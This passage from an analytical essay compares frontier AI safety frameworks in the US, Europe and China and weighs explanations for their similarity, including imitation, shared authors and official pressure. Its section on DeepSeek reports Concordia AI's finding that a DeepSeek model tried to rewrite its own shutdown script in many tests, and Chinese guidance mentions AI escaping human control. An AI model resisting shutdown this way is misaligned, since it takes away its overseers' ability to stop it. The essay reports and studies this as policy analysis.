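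Some of the charges are better supported than others. The signatories say Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges", but the company explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause. "Quietly" does fit the 27 other changes that Zhu found the company had not mentioned. The lobbying charge does not match events in Illinois, where Anthropic stayed out of the campaign against compulsory audits, though it may be true of other bills.

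In February, Anthropic had answered the charge about pausing by arguing that a pause by one company would let the least careful developers set the pace. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, described the company's reasoning similarly. "They believe no one else will act responsibly," he said in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Coxon and Anthropic thus agreed about the stakes and the race, but disagreed about whether a responsible person should take part in it.

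More than 1,000 AI workers, including Amodei and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, had also backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Support for having such methods now extends from Anthropic's leaders to some of its harshest critics. People can develop them together without agreeing when to use them, and Anthropic itself concluded that its thresholds had done little to create a consensus about risk.

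### How far the idea spread in China

If a small network of people produced the similarities, frameworks should differ where that network has less influence. China is a useful test because it has leading developers, its own regulators and a tense relationship with the United States.

Some of China's rules clearly developed independently. Since August 2023, a month before Anthropic's first policy, providers of AI services that can sway public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Assessors check for discrimination and conformity with "core socialist values", among other things. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in February 2025.

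Chinese officials also wrote about loss of control early. In September 2024, they warned in government guidance that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The third version of that guidance, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), was published on 14 September 2026. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, worked under the direction of the internet regulator. The document advises everyone who builds, deploys or uses AI, so it is not a developer's policy like the company frameworks, despite its title. The risks it covers range from invented answers and discrimination to foreign export controls and models that escape human control. It grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent the system is and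 how widely they use it. Capability thresholds in company frameworks are based only on how intelligent the system is.

TC260 also wants research into "consensus" norms for catastrophic risk, so it evidently does not think such norms exist yet. The guidance is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies, which would give it authority without making it law.

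#### What Chinese developers borrowed

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess and stress-test models before release. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields".

That same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a model framework for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. It is structured as an if-then commitment, in which crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laboratory has since applied the framework to current models.

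Zhang and colleagues propose that China require developers to have frameworks. They argue that capability thresholds and prepared safeguards fit prevention and monitoring, the first two phases of the country's emergency system. They say that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic risks and how to manage them.

This is plausible for the dangers, because any government with an emergency plan is likely to worry about weapons and cyberattacks. It is much less plausible for the method, because the American laws and the European Code that Zhang and colleagues cite as parallels drew on company frameworks, and their own proposal is modelled on existing company policies.

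DeepSeek's policy, published on 3 December 2026, is more direct evidence of borrowing. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. These are almost exactly the four dangers in the European Code, and the policy's title uses the EU's term "systemic risk". *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also refers to the red lines in the second version of the Shanghai framework.

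But DeepSeek adapted what it borrowed. It requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, a distinction that matters most to an open-weight developer. To decide whether to release the weights, it compares the model with the strongest open model available at the time and with leading closed models. This baseline changes as rivals release new models, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind use fixed baselines for biological risks.

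About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12 per cent with them. Concordia helped write a template for company policies and also tests the companies' models, so its role in China is much like METR's in the United States.

The two networks also overlap. A Concordia researcher helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* called for capability thresholds "set in advance" where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Murray of SaferAI. One of its three leaders was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had accused Anthropic of using its old commitments to dismiss critics. Agreement from China is therefore less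 independent than its politics would suggest.

Chinese companies have so far published little about their safety testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models from nine Chinese developers for safety results published by the companies. The researchers could match results to 31 of the models, only nine of which had them by launch. The companies may have tested many more in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they kept their 2024 promises.

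### Five explanations for the similarity

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | Developers and governments reach similar rules separately, from their own evidence, and set similar limits | Partly true of the dangers; false of the limits, which differ or are missing |
| Imitation | Later texts follow an earlier one, including its accidental features | Companies cite and adapt one another's texts, but Anthropic's biosafety-style levels did not become the common format |
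| Shared authors | The same people and organisations work on several texts | True in the United States and Europe, and increasingly in China |
| Legal or official pressure | Texts appear or change after an official demand and follow its headings | False in 2023; true of many texts from 2024 onwards |
| The least that all accept | Common provisions cost little; expensive ones are missing, vague or the first to go | Mostly true, though six companies' frameworks had all nine of METR's elements and Europe kept outside evaluation |

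Several of these explanations can apply to the same document. DeepSeek, for example, may have copied the European list because it admired the list, because its advisers already knew it, or because it expected to need it under European law.

Timing helps to separate these explanations. No government had demanded a framework when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, so official pressure cannot explain the first texts. It explains the later wave much better. Over half of the first twelve companies to announce frameworks did so in 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and the deadline in the Seoul commitments fell in February of that year.

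A company can also copy a rule because it has examined the rule and agrees with it. It should then be able to explain why the rule suits its own models. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks often do not explain why a threshold is set where it is, so it is hard to show that a company agreed after careful thought, even where it did.

Ignorance is a serious alternative to the last explanation, and may be why numerical limits on risk are missing. But it does not explain why most frameworks had no risk officer, or why California's legislature removed a compulsory audit, since experts supported such checks in 2023. Cost and inconvenience explain those omissions better than doubt among experts does.
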